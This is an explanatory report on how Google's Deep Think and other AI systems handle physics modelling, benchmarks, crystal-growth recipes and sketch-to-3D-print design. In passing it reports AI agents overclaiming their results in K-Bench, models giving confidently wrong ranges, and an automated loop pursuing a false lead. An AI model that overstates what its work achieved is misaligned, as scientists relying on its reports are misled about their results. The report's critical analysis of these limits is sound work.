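A model of a physical system, unlike a mathematical proof, has to agree with measurements. Google wrote in the announcement that Deep Think enables "researchers to interpret complex data, and engineers to model physical systems through code", and mentioned problems whose data is often messy or incomplete. Google DeepMind's later product page lists evaluating experimental data as one use. Neither page gives a dataset, a prompt or a result. The best-documented physics case is a calculation about cosmic strings, which involved no measurements, so most of the evidence on data analysis comes from tests of other models.

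### Propose, run and compare

The model usually works in a loop. It reads the data or a description of the system, proposes a formula or a simulation, and writes code that adjusts the unknown parameters. It then runs the code and compares the output with the data. If they disagree, it revises the formula or the code and tries again. Error messages and large misfits are useful because they come from running the code and don't depend on the model's assessment of its own work.

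The loop can only correct mistakes that show up in this comparison. Suppose the times in a file are in minutes but the code treats them as seconds. The curve fits just as well, but every decay time is wrong by a factor of 60. Extra measurements from the same file would not expose the error, because the code would misread their units too.

Code can also run without errors but compute the wrong quantity. A researcher might want the decay time, in which a signal falls to about 37% of its starting value, and get the half-life, which is 31% shorter. In other cases the formula leaves out part of the physics, and the fitted parameters shift to compensate.

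A model that repeatedly revises a formula against the same data may find one that fits by accident. If 20 wrong formulas each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 64% of the time.

### A decaying signal

Suppose a detector records the signal

100·exp(−*t*/10) + 10.

The decay time is 10, and there is a constant background of 10, perhaps from stray light. The researcher doesn't know this formula and has only two readings, 110 at *t* = 0 and 23.5 at *t* = 20. The model assumes a pure exponential, *A*·exp(−*t*/τ). The first reading gives *A* = 110, and the second gives

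τ = 20 / ln(110/23.5) ≈ 13.

The curve passes exactly through both points, but the decay time is 30% too long because the fit treats the background as part of a slower decay. A formula with two adjustable parameters can match any two falling readings, so the perfect fit is not evidence for the formula.

| Time | Signal | Pure exponential | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 110 | Fitted |
| 10 | 46.8 | 50.9 | Held back |
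| 20 | 23.5 | 23.5 | Fitted |
| 40 | 11.8 | 5.0 | Held back |

A measurement held back from the model can reveal the mistake, but some measurements do this much better than others. At *t* = 10 the prediction is only 9% too high, which noise could easily hide. At *t* = 40 it is less than half the true signal. The most useful measurement to hold back is one where the likely explanations predict very different values, which is often outside the range of the fitted data.

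Given the reading at *t* = 40, the model might add a constant to its formula. The three parameters then fit the three readings exactly and give a decay time of 10, which is correct this time. But the reading at *t* = 40 can't test the revised formula, because the model used it in the fit. A new reading at *t* = 60 could, since the revised formula predicts 10.2 and the pure exponential predicts 1.1. The researcher could also wait until *t* = 100, when almost only background remains, and measure the background directly.

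Google has done this kind of checking on real data, but with a separate system. Google Research (2026) describes Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), which writes and improves scientific software. Researchers used ERA to build a neural network that estimates carbon dioxide using data from a weather satellite not designed to measure it. They trained the network on sparse readings from two dedicated NASA instruments, then compared its estimates with the instruments' readings from other years and with measurements from ground stations.

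Google has also submitted weekly forecasts of flu hospitalisations for every US state since November 2025, and they have ranked at or near the top of a public leaderboard. This is an especially strict form of testing against held-back measurements, because nobody can tune a forecast to an outcome that hasn't happened yet. But Google Research mentions Deep Think in connection with only one of ERA's projects, the cosmic-string calculation.

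### The radiation from cosmic strings

Cosmic strings are hypothetical, extremely thin defects that may have formed as the early universe cooled. Loops of string would emit gravitational waves. Physicists became interested in cosmic strings again after pulsar timing arrays, which monitor the regular radio pulses of distant stars, detected a background of such waves.

A loop radiates at a series of frequencies, much as a guitar string sounds at a series of harmonics. For the class of loops in this calculation, the power at harmonic *N* is

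*P* = (32*G*μ² / π³*N*²) · *I*(*N*, α),

where *G* is the gravitational constant, μ is the string's mass per unit length and α is an angle that describes the loop's shape. The difficulty is all in *I*, which is an integral over every direction in space of *f*(*e*₁)·*f*(*e*₂), with

*f*(*t*) = (1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(*N*π*t*)) / (1 − *t*²).

Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the cosines of the angles between the direction and two fixed axes, which are α apart.

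The denominator is zero at *t* = ±1. For whole *N*, the numerator is also zero there and *f* approaches zero, so the integral is finite. However, the singularity can make individual terms infinite when the integral is split into simpler ones. David Storm and Robert Scherrer had this problem in *Gravitational Radiation Power Spectrum of Garfinkle-Vachaspati Cosmic String Loops* (2024), where their way of splitting the integral failed for odd harmonics. Scherrer returned to the spectrum in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), but according to Google Research that attempt solved only the case α = 90°.

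*Solving an Open Problem in Theoretical Physics using AI-Assisted Discovery* (Brenner, Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2026) describes how Google's system found a general solution. Deep Think was prompted with the integral and asked for an analytical formula and a Python function to compute it. A program compared the function's output with high-precision numerical integration at random values and returned any errors to the model. A tree search selected which partial solutions to develop. It explored about 600 candidates, and the numerical check eliminated more than 80% of them.

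Whenever a method worked, the researchers could add it to the prompt with an instruction not to use it again. This produced six methods. Three of them write *f* as a sum of powers of *t*, which is mathematically correct but numerically unstable, because huge terms have to cancel. At *N* = 20, the largest terms in the cosine series are around 10²⁶. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so the rounding errors would be around 10¹⁰. One of these three methods failed completely at *N* = 20.

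The best solution uses Gegenbauer polynomials, a family of polynomials *G*ₖ(*t*) that suits this integral. To find how much of each polynomial a function contains, one multiplies the function by the polynomial and by a fixed weight, then integrates. For this family the weight is 1 − *t*², which is exactly the troublesome denominator. The integral of *f*(*t*)·*G*ₖ(*t*)·(1 − *t*²) from −1 to 1 is therefore just the integral of

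(1 − (−1)ᴺ cos(*N*π*t*)) · *G*ₖ(*t*),

which reduces to a standard Bessel function. Converting the result to the more familiar Legendre polynomials *P*₂ⱼ gives

*I*(*N*, α) = 4π · Σ *c*ⱼ² *P*₂ⱼ(cos α) / (4*j* + 1),

summed over *j* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The first coefficient, *c*₀, is half the integral of (1 − cos *x*)/*x* from 0 to 2π*N*, and each later one needs only a finite sum of Bessel functions. For *N* = 1 and α = 90°, the first three terms are 18.67, −2.48 and 0.02, so the total is already close to its final value of about 16.2.

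Luong and Mirrokni write that this approach collapsed an infinite series into a "closed form, finite sum". Each coefficient is such a sum, but the full answer is still an infinite series, as Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge.

Getting the finite sums also took human intervention. The search had produced coefficients that were themselves infinite sums, and a researcher gave them to a larger version of Deep Think, asking it to check the proofs and look for simplifications. It found a missing factor in another of the six methods. Correcting this revealed a link between the two methods that made the sums finite. The automated search had missed the error, possibly because the program tested the code rather than the written derivation. Brenner and colleagues say in their abstract that AI solved the problem autonomously, but later describe this step as a hand-off between a person and the AI.

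They then asked for a simple formula for large *N*. Its first version did not match the numerical values closely enough, so they asked for the next term. With further prompting, Deep Think found

*I* ≈ (4π / sin²α) · [γ + ln(*N*π sin α) + cos α · ln tan(α/2)],

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. For *N* = 1 and α = 90° this gives 21.6, far from the correct 16.2. Brenner and colleagues compared the formula with the exact series at *N* = 10, 100 and 1,000. It was slightly off at 10 and converged to the series as *N* grew.

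These comparisons are strong evidence that the formulas are right, because a computer can evaluate the original integral independently. They can't show whether cosmic strings exist or whether real loops would move as the calculation assumes. Brenner and colleagues do not claim that the problem has deep significance for physics. The case supports Google's claim about modelling physical systems in code, at least when there is an accurate numerical answer to compare with. It provides little evidence about noisy data.

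### CMT-Benchmark

Google also cited Deep Think's score of 50.5% on CMT-Benchmark as a sign of proficiency in advanced theoretical physics. The benchmark covers condensed matter theory, which explains how large numbers of interacting particles produce effects such as superconductivity. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025) contains 50 original problems written by an international panel of postdocs and professors, who chose questions they would expect a strong graduate student to answer. Michael Brenner, who worked on the cosmic-string calculation, was on the panel.

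The panel wrote the problems in a shared spreadsheet that could send drafts to three Gemini models and GPT-4o. Panel members could see where the models failed and make their questions harder or clearer. If all four models failed to solve a problem, another expert checked it and its solution before the panel accepted it.

One question gives a quantum wavefunction ψ(*x*) that changes when the system makes a quarter turn. From several formulas, a model must pick all those that restore the symmetry, with no partial credit. Adding the four rotated copies of ψ works because another quarter turn only changes the order of the terms, but adding the same rotated copy four times doesn't work. None of the 17 models that Pan and colleagues tested solved any problem in this category.

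A program grades almost all the answers. It converts the final result into a form that a computer algebra system can handle and checks whether it equals the author's answer. The comparison is harder for quantum operators, because their order matters. If *c*† adds an electron to a state and *c* removes one, then *cc*† equals 1 − *c*†*c*, although the two expressions look different. The program rewrites such expressions in a standard order before comparing them. Because it does not check the reasoning, a model can get credit for a correct answer with a faulty derivation, as Deep Think would have for its answers to the Olympiad snail problem.

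In 2025 the best model, GPT-5, solved 30% of the problems, and the average was 11.4%. Google DeepMind compares Deep Think's 50.5% with 41.0% for GPT-5.2, 39.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 17.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. There are only 50 problems, each worth two percentage points, so 50.5% must be an average over several runs. A different selection of problems of similar difficulty could easily move the score by seven points. The lead over GPT-5.2 is therefore less certain than the large improvement since 2025.

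Reference answers can also be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of physics benchmarks, in which flaws in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the error cases examined. The auditors concluded that such tests substantially understate how well models solve clearly stated problems. They also tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had worked on open conjectures in mathematics, but the agents made much less progress. CMT-Benchmark likewise uses clearly stated problems, and its questions contain no experimental data to interpret.

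### Finding planets in real data

*Stargazer* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests data analysis more directly, and the models it covers include Gemini 3.1 Pro, on which the February Deep Think runs. A planet's gravity makes its star move slightly towards and away from Earth. AI agents received measurements of this motion and had to work out how many planets there were and what their orbits were. They could write and run Python, submit several answers and revise them after feedback. Of the 120 tasks, 100 used simulated stars and 20 used published observations.

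An agent's solution passed if it fit the measurements, described them better than a flat line, contained the right number of planets and closely matched their orbits. On the simulated stars, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 71.7% of the easy tasks, 35% of the medium ones and 5% of the hard ones. A conventional program that used no language model scored 95%, 35% and 5%. It followed a fixed procedure: search for regular periods, fit an orbit and add planets only when they improved the fit enough.

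None of the eight models solved any of the 20 real cases. All the solutions they submitted described the data better than a flat line, and 40% also fitted the measurements closely enough, but none matched the orbits. In the closest attempts, the agents found the right orbital periods but overestimated how strongly the planets pulled on their stars. As in the decay example, the parameters were wrong despite a good fit.

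Astronomers had already solved all 20 cases, and Liu and colleagues recovered the published values with standard software, so the data contained the answers. But they do not report how the conventional program performed on the real cases, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure is specific to language models. All eight models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### When the simulator is wrong

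A November test with newer models is even closer to the decay example. In *SciResearch-Eval*, Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora (2026) asked agents to measure the thermal properties of a plate by heating one side. The agents were given one experiment, could design four more and had a simulator to fit to the results. For each property, such as how easily heat flows through the material, they had to report a range they were 95% sure contained the true value.

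In some tasks the simulator left out real physics. For example, the plate might contain a glued joint that slows the heat, while the simulator treated it as a single piece. In one such case the best fit looked nearly perfect but put the conductivity 12% too low. The small remaining differences between the curve and the data were a clue to the error, because they formed a pattern instead of scattering randomly. Weston and colleagues knew the true values because the plates came from a separate, more detailed simulation.

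Nine models each attempted 93 tasks three times. The current models did well when the simulator was adequate or when they could choose a correct one from a list. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 38 tasks in which the simulator lacked some of the physics and no correct one was available. The score adds the width of each range to 40 times the distance by which it misses the truth, both on a logarithmic scale, so lower is better. A score of about 0.01 is excellent, and a score above 1 means the model was confidently wrong.

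| Model | Ranges containing the true value | Score at default setting | Best score at any tested setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 0.037 | 0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62% | 0.77 | 0.028 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 56% | 0.75 | 0.097 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49% | 1.35 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38% | 1.43 | Only default tested |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22% | 2.07 | 2.07 |

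Astra's typical error was about 0.2%, compared with 17% for Opus, so it did not succeed by giving wide ranges. Astra and Fable designed experiments in which the missing physics had little effect, such as heating the plate gently. Even when Astra did not identify the missing physics, its ranges contained the true value 82% of the time. Opus identified the missing physics less often, and when it did, its ranges contained the true value only 77% of the time.

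The results also show a limit to the advice to hold back a measurement. Each agent had to predict the result of an experiment it could not run, at three times the permitted power and duration. In every task with missing physics, the current Claude models and Astra gave a range that contained the result, even though many of the properties they reported were wrong. So while a failed prediction is good evidence against a model of the system, the model's parameters may not be real properties of the material even when its prediction succeeds. A successful prediction is even weaker evidence if the predicted range is wide.

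The results from Weston and colleagues bear on Deep Think's main idea of spending more computation on a question, but they can't be applied to it directly because the study did not test Gemini. At higher effort settings, Opus improved more than tenfold and nearly matched Astra, though it needed 13 to 31 times as much reasoning. The older and open-weight models gained nothing. Telling the models to give wider ranges did not help, while telling them the right strategy improved their scores but barely changed how often their ranges contained the true value.

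### Research projects and everyday requests

Both tests give the agent a narrow problem and a fixed set of tools. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) covers whole projects, from reading the literature to writing a paper, in 56 tasks that 42 physicists based on their own research. The best of 26 configurations passed 46 of 168 runs, or 27%. According to a manual review, failures came mainly from loose reasoning and limited expert intuition, and less from gaps in knowledge or errors in carrying out the work.

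*K-Bench* (2026) compares nine leading models on requests that scientists had sent to an AI agent. Three judges assessed each of the 1,602 runs without knowing which model they were assessing. Overclaiming was the most common fault, appearing in 31.4% of the assessments, and nearly half the runs ended without producing a file. Every model scored lower for scientific accuracy than for communication, so a well-written analysis may still need its numbers checked.

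## Designing a recipe for growing thin films at Duke

The Wang Lab at Duke University used Deep Think to improve its methods for growing complex crystals, in the hope of finding new semiconductor materials. Deep Think designed a recipe (a list of growth settings) for thin films larger than 100 μm, a tenth of a millimetre. Google, which presented the work in February 2026, says this met a precise target that had been difficult to reach with earlier methods. A recipe can be tested more directly than an analysis of existing data, because someone can follow it and look at what grows.

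Google's announcement does not name the material or the growth method. It gives no temperatures, pressures, gas flows or times, so nobody could use it to repeat the growth. It also does not say whether the earlier difficulty was common across the field or specific to this lab.

The lab belongs to Haozhe "Harry" Wang, who joined Duke University in 2023 as an assistant professor of electrical and computer engineering. He develops ways to make electronic materials with atomic precision, by both adding and removing material, according to Duke Engineering's *Duke's Semiconductor Game Changers*. For his doctorate, he worked on producing large areas of two-dimensional semiconductors, which are crystals one or a few layers of atoms thick.

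### Three semiconductors at the first attempt

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) gives a better idea of how the lab uses Deep Think. The paper describes a test of Co-Scientist, a Google system in which several Gemini agents propose hypotheses and plan experiments. With Deep Think, the system took minutes to adapt growth recipes to the lab's constraints. The lab then grew single layers of three semiconductors, MoS₂, MoSe₂ and WS₂, each in one attempt. MoS₂ is a sheet of molybdenum atoms between two sheets of sulphur atoms. MoSe₂ has selenium instead of sulphur, and WS₂ has tungsten instead of molybdenum.

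*一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026), an interview with Wang, describes how the lab had worked before. Students lined up the conditions from different papers, adjusted them for their own furnace, gas lines and samples, and tried them one by one. They expected to need several more months. Wang's team had found that many published results depended on particular equipment, modifications or habits, so they gave the system the lab's existing conditions along with the literature. That way, it chose only among options the lab could carry out.

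The months are the students' forecast, and nobody ran their search in parallel to check it. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that summarised The Decoder's report on the paper, gives a smaller saving, from days to minutes, for developing a recipe. It also reports that crystals grown in the fast mode were smaller and less uniform than those from optimised recipes. The first attempt therefore produced the material, but the recipe still needed improving. People still had to load the samples, and Samuel Schmidgall, the lead author, said it was unknown whether the recipes would work in other laboratories.

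Three successes in three attempts are encouraging, but a method that works only half the time would do the same one time in eight. Repeating a single recipe would be a better test of its reliability. Showing with 95% confidence that a recipe works at least 90% of the time would take 29 successes in a row. 孙 similarly writes that the hard part of such work is growing a material reliably a hundred times.

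### A material with less literature behind it

The lab's other experiment with the system went more slowly. It concerned a material resembling Ti₃C₂Tₓ, a titanium carbide in the MXene family of two-dimensional metal carbides and nitrides, where T stands for atoms or groups attached to the surface. The usual way to make it uses harmful etching chemicals. Growing it from vapour avoids the etching, but the conventional starting material, titanium tetrachloride, is toxic and reacts violently with air.

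The AI suggested hexachloroethane instead, a powder that is fairly stable in air. It contains carbon and chlorine, but the titanium has to come from another source. The AI then generated more than 200 recipes. After about 25 experiments, the researchers measured a peak characteristic of the target material. Schmidgall and colleagues report a layered material that shares key structural features with Ti₃C₂Tₓ, but they say confirming its atomic structure will take more experiments.

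The system grew MoS₂, one of the three semiconductors, on its first attempt, and many laboratories have published ways to grow that material. The MXene was new to the lab, and the system's first recipes did not produce it. This difference would be expected if the system mainly selects and adapts published methods. Two cases can't establish that pattern, but they are a reason not to assume that the system would grow an unfamiliar compound on its first attempt.

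### Width or thickness

Google does not say whether 100 μm is the films' width or thickness, but width is far more likely. A single layer of MoS₂ is about 0.65 nanometres thick, so a film 100 μm thick would contain roughly 150,000 layers and be about as thick as a sheet of paper, which few people would call a thin film. The lab's later work with Deep Think also concerned single layers, though the February films may not have been one of the same three materials.

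If the 100 μm figure is a width, it could describe either a single crystal, whose atoms all follow the same pattern, or a continuous film made of many smaller crystals. The boundaries between crystals can trap or scatter electrons, so for electronics the size of the crystals often matters more than the size of the film.

Neither would have been a record. *Mixed-Salt Enhanced Chemical Vapor Deposition of Two-Dimensional Transition Metal Dichalcogenides*, a 2021 paper, cites earlier work on "sub-millimeter" single crystals of MoSe₂ and wafer-scale films of related materials. "Sub-millimeter" would be an odd description for anything under 100 μm. Google's claim about earlier methods therefore makes most sense if it refers to the Wang Lab's own equipment or to a less familiar material.

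### How a film grows from vapour

The Duke lab has a semi-automated reactor for chemical vapour deposition, in which gases react on a hot surface and leave a solid behind. For MoS₂, a simple version of the process has four stages:

1. **Supply.** A furnace heats a molybdenum compound and sulphur until they give off vapour. A flow of inert gas carries the vapour to a flat piece of sapphire or oxidised silicon.
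2. **Nucleation.** Atoms land on the surface, wander about and sometimes leave again. Where enough of them meet, they form a nucleus, a cluster large enough to keep growing.
3. **Spreading.** New atoms attach mainly to the edges of the nucleus, so the crystal becomes wider while staying one layer thick. If the conditions are wrong, a second layer starts on top.
4. **Merging.** Neighbouring crystals meet. If their atomic patterns line up, they can join into one crystal, and otherwise a boundary remains between them.

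Researchers have watched the middle of this process with an electron microscope. *Atomically resolved two-dimensional amorphous nuclei formed during MoS2 chemical vapor deposition* reports that the first clusters of MoS₂ are disordered and become crystalline only when they reach a critical size. Some nuclei then merged or attached to each other in matching orientations, which probably helps larger single crystals form.

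An invented example shows how these stages limit crystal width. One square centimetre contains 10,000 squares measuring 100 × 100 μm, so if every crystal is to reach a width of 100 μm, it can hold at most about 10,000 nuclei, one per square. If the crystals widen by 10 μm a minute, they reach that width in ten minutes. Running the furnace for longer doesn't make them wider, because they have already met.

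More generally, with *N* nuclei per square centimetre, evenly spaced crystals meet when they are about 10,000/√*N* micrometres wide. Hotter or richer conditions may speed up growth but also create more nuclei:

| Conditions | Nuclei per cm² | Width growth | Crystals meet after | Width when they meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10,000 | 10 μm a minute | 10 minutes | 100 μm |
| Hotter and richer | 40,000 | 20 μm a minute | 2.5 minutes | 50 μm |
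| Hotter, with nucleation suppressed | 2,500 | 20 μm a minute | 10 minutes | 200 μm |

The second recipe grows crystals twice as fast but leaves them half as wide. The third does better on both speed and width, but it requires a way to speed up growth without adding nuclei. Salts are one candidate, and the 2021 paper cites a study in which they suppressed the nucleation of MoS₂.

Real nuclei do not form in a square grid, and if they appear at random, the average distance from one nucleus to its nearest neighbour is only half the spacing in the table. A grower who wants most crystals to reach 100 μm should therefore aim for closer to 2,500 nuclei per square centimetre. Nuclei can also keep forming during the run, and the late ones have less time and space to grow.

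### Why good recipes are hard to find

In the example, the time that works depends on the growth rate and the number of nuclei, which depend on the temperature and the supply of material. Pressure and gas flow also affect the supply. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026), a review of automated methods for choosing experiments, notes that semiconductor growth requires controlling composition, crystal quality, defects and interfaces at once, often within a narrow and poorly understood range of settings.

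Changing one setting at a time can miss such a range. Suppose a recipe gives crystals 40 μm wide. Raising either the temperature or the oxygen alone reduces them to 30 μm, but raising both gives 90 μm. Someone who tests each change separately will conclude that the original recipe is best.

Gallium oxide films provide a real example of this kind of interaction. The review describes an automated search for settings that would produce single-crystal films of gallium oxide by sputtering, a method that knocks atoms off a solid target. Nobody had made single-crystal gallium oxide films this way before. After the search, the researchers analysed all the runs and found that four settings explained most of the results. The effects of these settings mostly added up, except that the effect of temperature depended on the amount of oxygen. Having only one important interaction makes searching much simpler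 than if every setting affected every other.

Testing every combination is rarely practical, though. Four settings with five values each make 625 recipes, which would take more than ten months to test at two furnace runs every day.

Published recipes narrow the search but often omit important details. *Are we facing a reproducibility crises in materials synthesis?* (2026), a systematic review that covers MoS₂ growth, cites a paper devoted to the shape of the crucible that holds the starting material. Few growers would think to report that shape unless they already knew it affected the crystals. Laboratories also seldom publish failed runs, so the literature, and therefore any language model trained on it, covers many settings that worked somewhere and few that did not.

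### Choosing the next run with Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is the standard way to search a large space with few experiments. After each run, a statistical model predicts the result of every untried recipe *x* and gives an uncertainty for the prediction. A simple rule then chooses the recipe with the highest value of

μ(*x*) + κσ(*x*),

where μ is the predicted result, σ is the uncertainty and κ sets how much to favour the unknown. Suppose the model predicts crystals of 60 ± 5 μm for one recipe and 50 ± 30 μm for another. With κ = 1 the scores are 65 and 80, so the lab tries the second. Even if it fails, the result improves the next prediction.

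The same kind of statistical model can learn from a laboratory's existing results. In *Process-Technology Co-optimization for 2D-FETs*, Yang, Shah and colleagues (2026) measured thousands of transistors made from two-dimensional semiconductors and used the data to predict how untried fabrication recipes would perform. Their experiments agreed closely with the predictions. The predictions apply within the range of processes the team had explored, and they reflect the team's own equipment, including details of it that nobody recorded.

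Wenbin Kang, a mechanical engineer at City University of Hong Kong who was not involved in the Duke work, told 孙 that Bayesian optimization needs experiments to find an answer, whereas Deep Think derived its recipes directly from knowledge of the process. If the result holds up, he said, Deep Think's approach is orders of magnitude more efficient.

That may prove right for well-studied materials, but his comparison favours the language model because a Bayesian search that starts from random settings makes no use of the literature. An experienced grower working with MoS₂ would start from a published recipe. A fair test would count the furnace runs each approach needs to reach the same crystal width in the same furnace, and would include a student who only copies the best published recipe. Without the student's results, it is impossible to tell how much of the first-attempt success came from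 Deep Think's adjustments and how much from the good recipes that already exist for these materials.

### What a language model adds and lacks

A language model's clearest advantage is that it can propose options nobody listed in advance. A Bayesian search over temperature, pressure and gas flow covers only those variables, so it would never have proposed hexachloroethane. Replacing a dangerous chemical with a safer one takes knowledge of chemistry that the furnace's data doesn't contain.

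The model can also give a reason for a setting, which the lab can test separately from the recipe. If it recommends less molybdenum vapour to reduce nucleation, the lab can count the crystals under a microscope. Fewer but still narrow crystals would suggest that the reasoning was right and the run too short. An unchanged number would count against the reasoning, even if the crystals were wider. The lab couldn't make this diagnosis from a list of settings alone. However, a student might keep using a bad recipe because the reason for it sounds convincing.

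The model lacks the experience of having done the work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* distinguishes the explicit knowledge in papers and textbooks, which models have a great deal of, from the tacit craft that scientists build up through years of practice and failure. In crystal growth, that craft might include knowing that a furnace runs hotter than its display indicates. The Duke team supplied the lab's own conditions, but this helps only with the knowledge that somebody can put into words.

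Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* suggests that AI models can propose new materials without finding a plausible way to make them. It tested seven models on finding new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, for use in stacked computer chips. All seven found candidates that passed the computational checks, and the best averaged four per run. Only one model produced a material with a plausible synthesis route, and it produced only one such material. Inventing a route to an unknown compound is much harder than adapting a recipe for MoS₂, and the models had to find the compound first.

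The two approaches also work well together. A language model can propose the materials, safe limits and a starting recipe, and Bayesian optimization can then use the results of each run, including failures, to improve the settings. That would suit the Duke semiconductors, because the first attempt produced crystals whose size and uniformity could still be improved.

### Laboratories that run the experiments themselves

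Automated laboratories aim to speed up the trials rather than the choice of recipe. In the A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders, an algorithm proposes a recipe, robots carry it out, and another program identifies the product so that the algorithm can use the result in its next proposal. *Progress and Prospect of AI in ARPES Workflow* (2026), a review of AI in a technique for studying electrons in crystals, describes this loop and says that extending it from powders to high-quality single crystals and films remains an important challenge. A powder only needs the right composition and structure, whereas a film also needs a smooth surface, the right thickness and few defects.

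Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has automated the growth of one such film, ultrathin WSe₂. Its method, pulsed laser deposition, uses laser pulses to vaporise a solid target, and the vapour settles on a surface. Language models with access to the literature generate hypotheses, the automated system grows the film, and other AI models relate the measurements to the film's properties. The laboratory's *First-ever autonomous material synthesis by pulsed laser deposition* reports a 10- to 100-fold increase in the speed of exploration and synthesis. This figure doesn't show how the films compare with the best grown by hand or how much the language models contributed.

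Duke's setup is less automated. Wang told 孙 that it is not a fully closed loop because people remain very important, and that he prefers to call it an end-to-end collaboration between people and AI. The lab had already automated part of the inspection with its ATOMIC microscope. *Welcome Your New Lab Mate* (Tie, 2025) reports that the microscope uses ChatGPT and an image model from Meta to analyse two-dimensional materials about as accurately as a trained graduate student, in a fraction of the time. It finds the samples, moves the field of view, takes pictures and picks out the good crystals, which is most of the measurement needed for a recipe meant to produce crystals of a certain width.

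An automated loop can also pursue a false result. In October, Google described AI agents that design molecules and test them with a liquid-handling robot. In one experiment with the protein myoglobin, the system identified a molecule as an improvement, but 张 (2026), in *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试*, reports that adding controls showed the molecule did not recognise its target at all. The system then changed its design rules, and the next round went better. In crystal growth, a comparable control would be to run the lab's old recipe in the same furnace in the same week. Without this control, larger crystals from the new recipe might be due to a clean tube or a fresh bottle of powder.

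Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, describes automated laboratories that run around the clock on problems from battery chemistry to cancer therapies but still rely on graduate students for repairs.

### More ideas than experiments

The time a Deep Think recipe saves depends mainly on how many furnace runs it avoids. Suppose a student takes thirteen days to develop a recipe, with three days of writing and ten runs at one a day. If AI cuts the writing to minutes but the lab still needs ten runs, the work takes about ten days. If the first run succeeds, the lab avoids the other nine runs and saves nine more days.

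When the first run doesn't succeed, writing recipes faster mostly leaves more of them waiting to be tested. The MXene work is a small example. The system generated more than 200 recipes, and the researchers had tried about 25 when they saw the peak. At two runs a day, testing all 200 would have taken about 100 working days. Someone had to decide which to try, and choosing well mattered more than having many recipes.

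Scientists in many fields seem to be in a similar position. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who estimated that AI saves them an average of nearly seven hours a week. They put most of that time into more research, but also reported a larger backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI's output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as some stages of research become easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, similarly notes that the researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

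These are the scientists' own estimates, in a study led by researchers at Google and Google DeepMind, and a survey can't show how the backlogs would have changed without AI. A growing backlog isn't necessarily bad, because a lab with 200 plausible recipes is better off than one with none, provided it has a good way to rank them. But when ideas are easy to generate, another furnace or a faster microscope may increase a lab's output more than a better source of recipes would.

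## From a sketch to a 3D-printable part

In Google's demonstration, Deep Think starts from a drawing. According to Google, it analyses the drawing, models the complex shape and generates a file for 3D printing. Anyone with a 3D printer can try out such a file, whereas testing a crystal recipe takes a reactor and a trained student. The written announcement does not identify the object, the file format or the printer. It also leaves out what the user supplied besides the drawing, and whether anyone printed the object and used it.

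Google gives even less detail about the early test by Anupam Pathak, who works in its devices division. Pathak is a mechanical engineer with a doctorate from the University of Michigan. He developed Liftware, self-stabilising spoons and forks for people with hand tremors or limited movement, according to the Computer History Museum's *Anupam Pathak*. He also led the company of the same name. Google's announcement mentions only design, but Google DeepMind later described the same test as "design and prototyping", which suggests somebody made a part. Neither version names a component or gives the time saved. An engineer with his experience could have judged the parts, so his verdict would have been worth publishing.

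Two blogs describe a more specific object, a bridge modelled on a spider's web. 33d.ch's *How to Use Google Gemini for Interactive 3D Models and Advanced Creation* reports that Markus Buehler, an engineering professor at MIT, used Deep Think to design and print it. *Google Unveils Gemini 3*, a post by a 3D-printing company, adds that Buehler valued being able to change a design by conversation. 33d.ch also mentions a load test with an Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop computer, but it is unclear whether the computer simulated the load or was placed on the bridge. Neither blog gives the bridge's dimensions or the load it carried, so this is weak evidence that Deep Think can design a part that bears weight.

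### How a drawing becomes an object

Google has not published how Deep Think builds a shape. Language models commonly do it by writing code for computer-aided design (CAD) software. *Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) includes a short program of this kind, which a language model wrote in OpenSCAD, a language for describing solid shapes. The program makes an L-shaped bracket from two blocks. The vertical leg is `cube([30, 10, 40])`, which means 30 mm wide, 10 mm thick and 40 mm high. The base is `cube([30, 40, 10])`. The program joins the blocks and cuts a square hole through the leg. Suppose the hole is 10 mm wide and someone wants this bracket from a drawing. The work then has six steps:

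1. The model reads the outlines, labels and any written dimensions, and works out what the object is.
2. It infers the depth and the sides that the drawing does not show.
3. It writes code that builds the shape from blocks, cylinders, cuts and other operations.
4. The CAD software runs the code and exports a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. The bracket needs 40 of them.
5. Another program, the slicer, cuts the mesh into layers and plans the printer's path through each. With layers 0.2 mm thick, the upright bracket has 200.
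6. The printer lays down the material, layer by layer.

A model that can run its own code can also look at images of the resulting design and revise the code before anyone prints the part.

### What a flat drawing leaves open

From the front, the bracket looks like a rectangle 30 mm wide and 40 mm high with a small square in it. The square could be a hole, a shallow pocket or a raised block. The view doesn't show how thick the leg is, whether there is a base, or how far the base extends. A side view would settle most of this, which is why engineering drawings usually include several views. A perspective sketch gives some idea of depth but still doesn't show the back.

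An unlabelled sketch doesn't show how big the part should be. A user can set the scale by giving one known length. If a bracket should be 40 mm high and the sketch is 80 mm high, the model can halve every measurement. But people don't draw exactly to scale, and a 5% error on a 10 mm hole is half a millimetre, which can stop a bolt from fitting.

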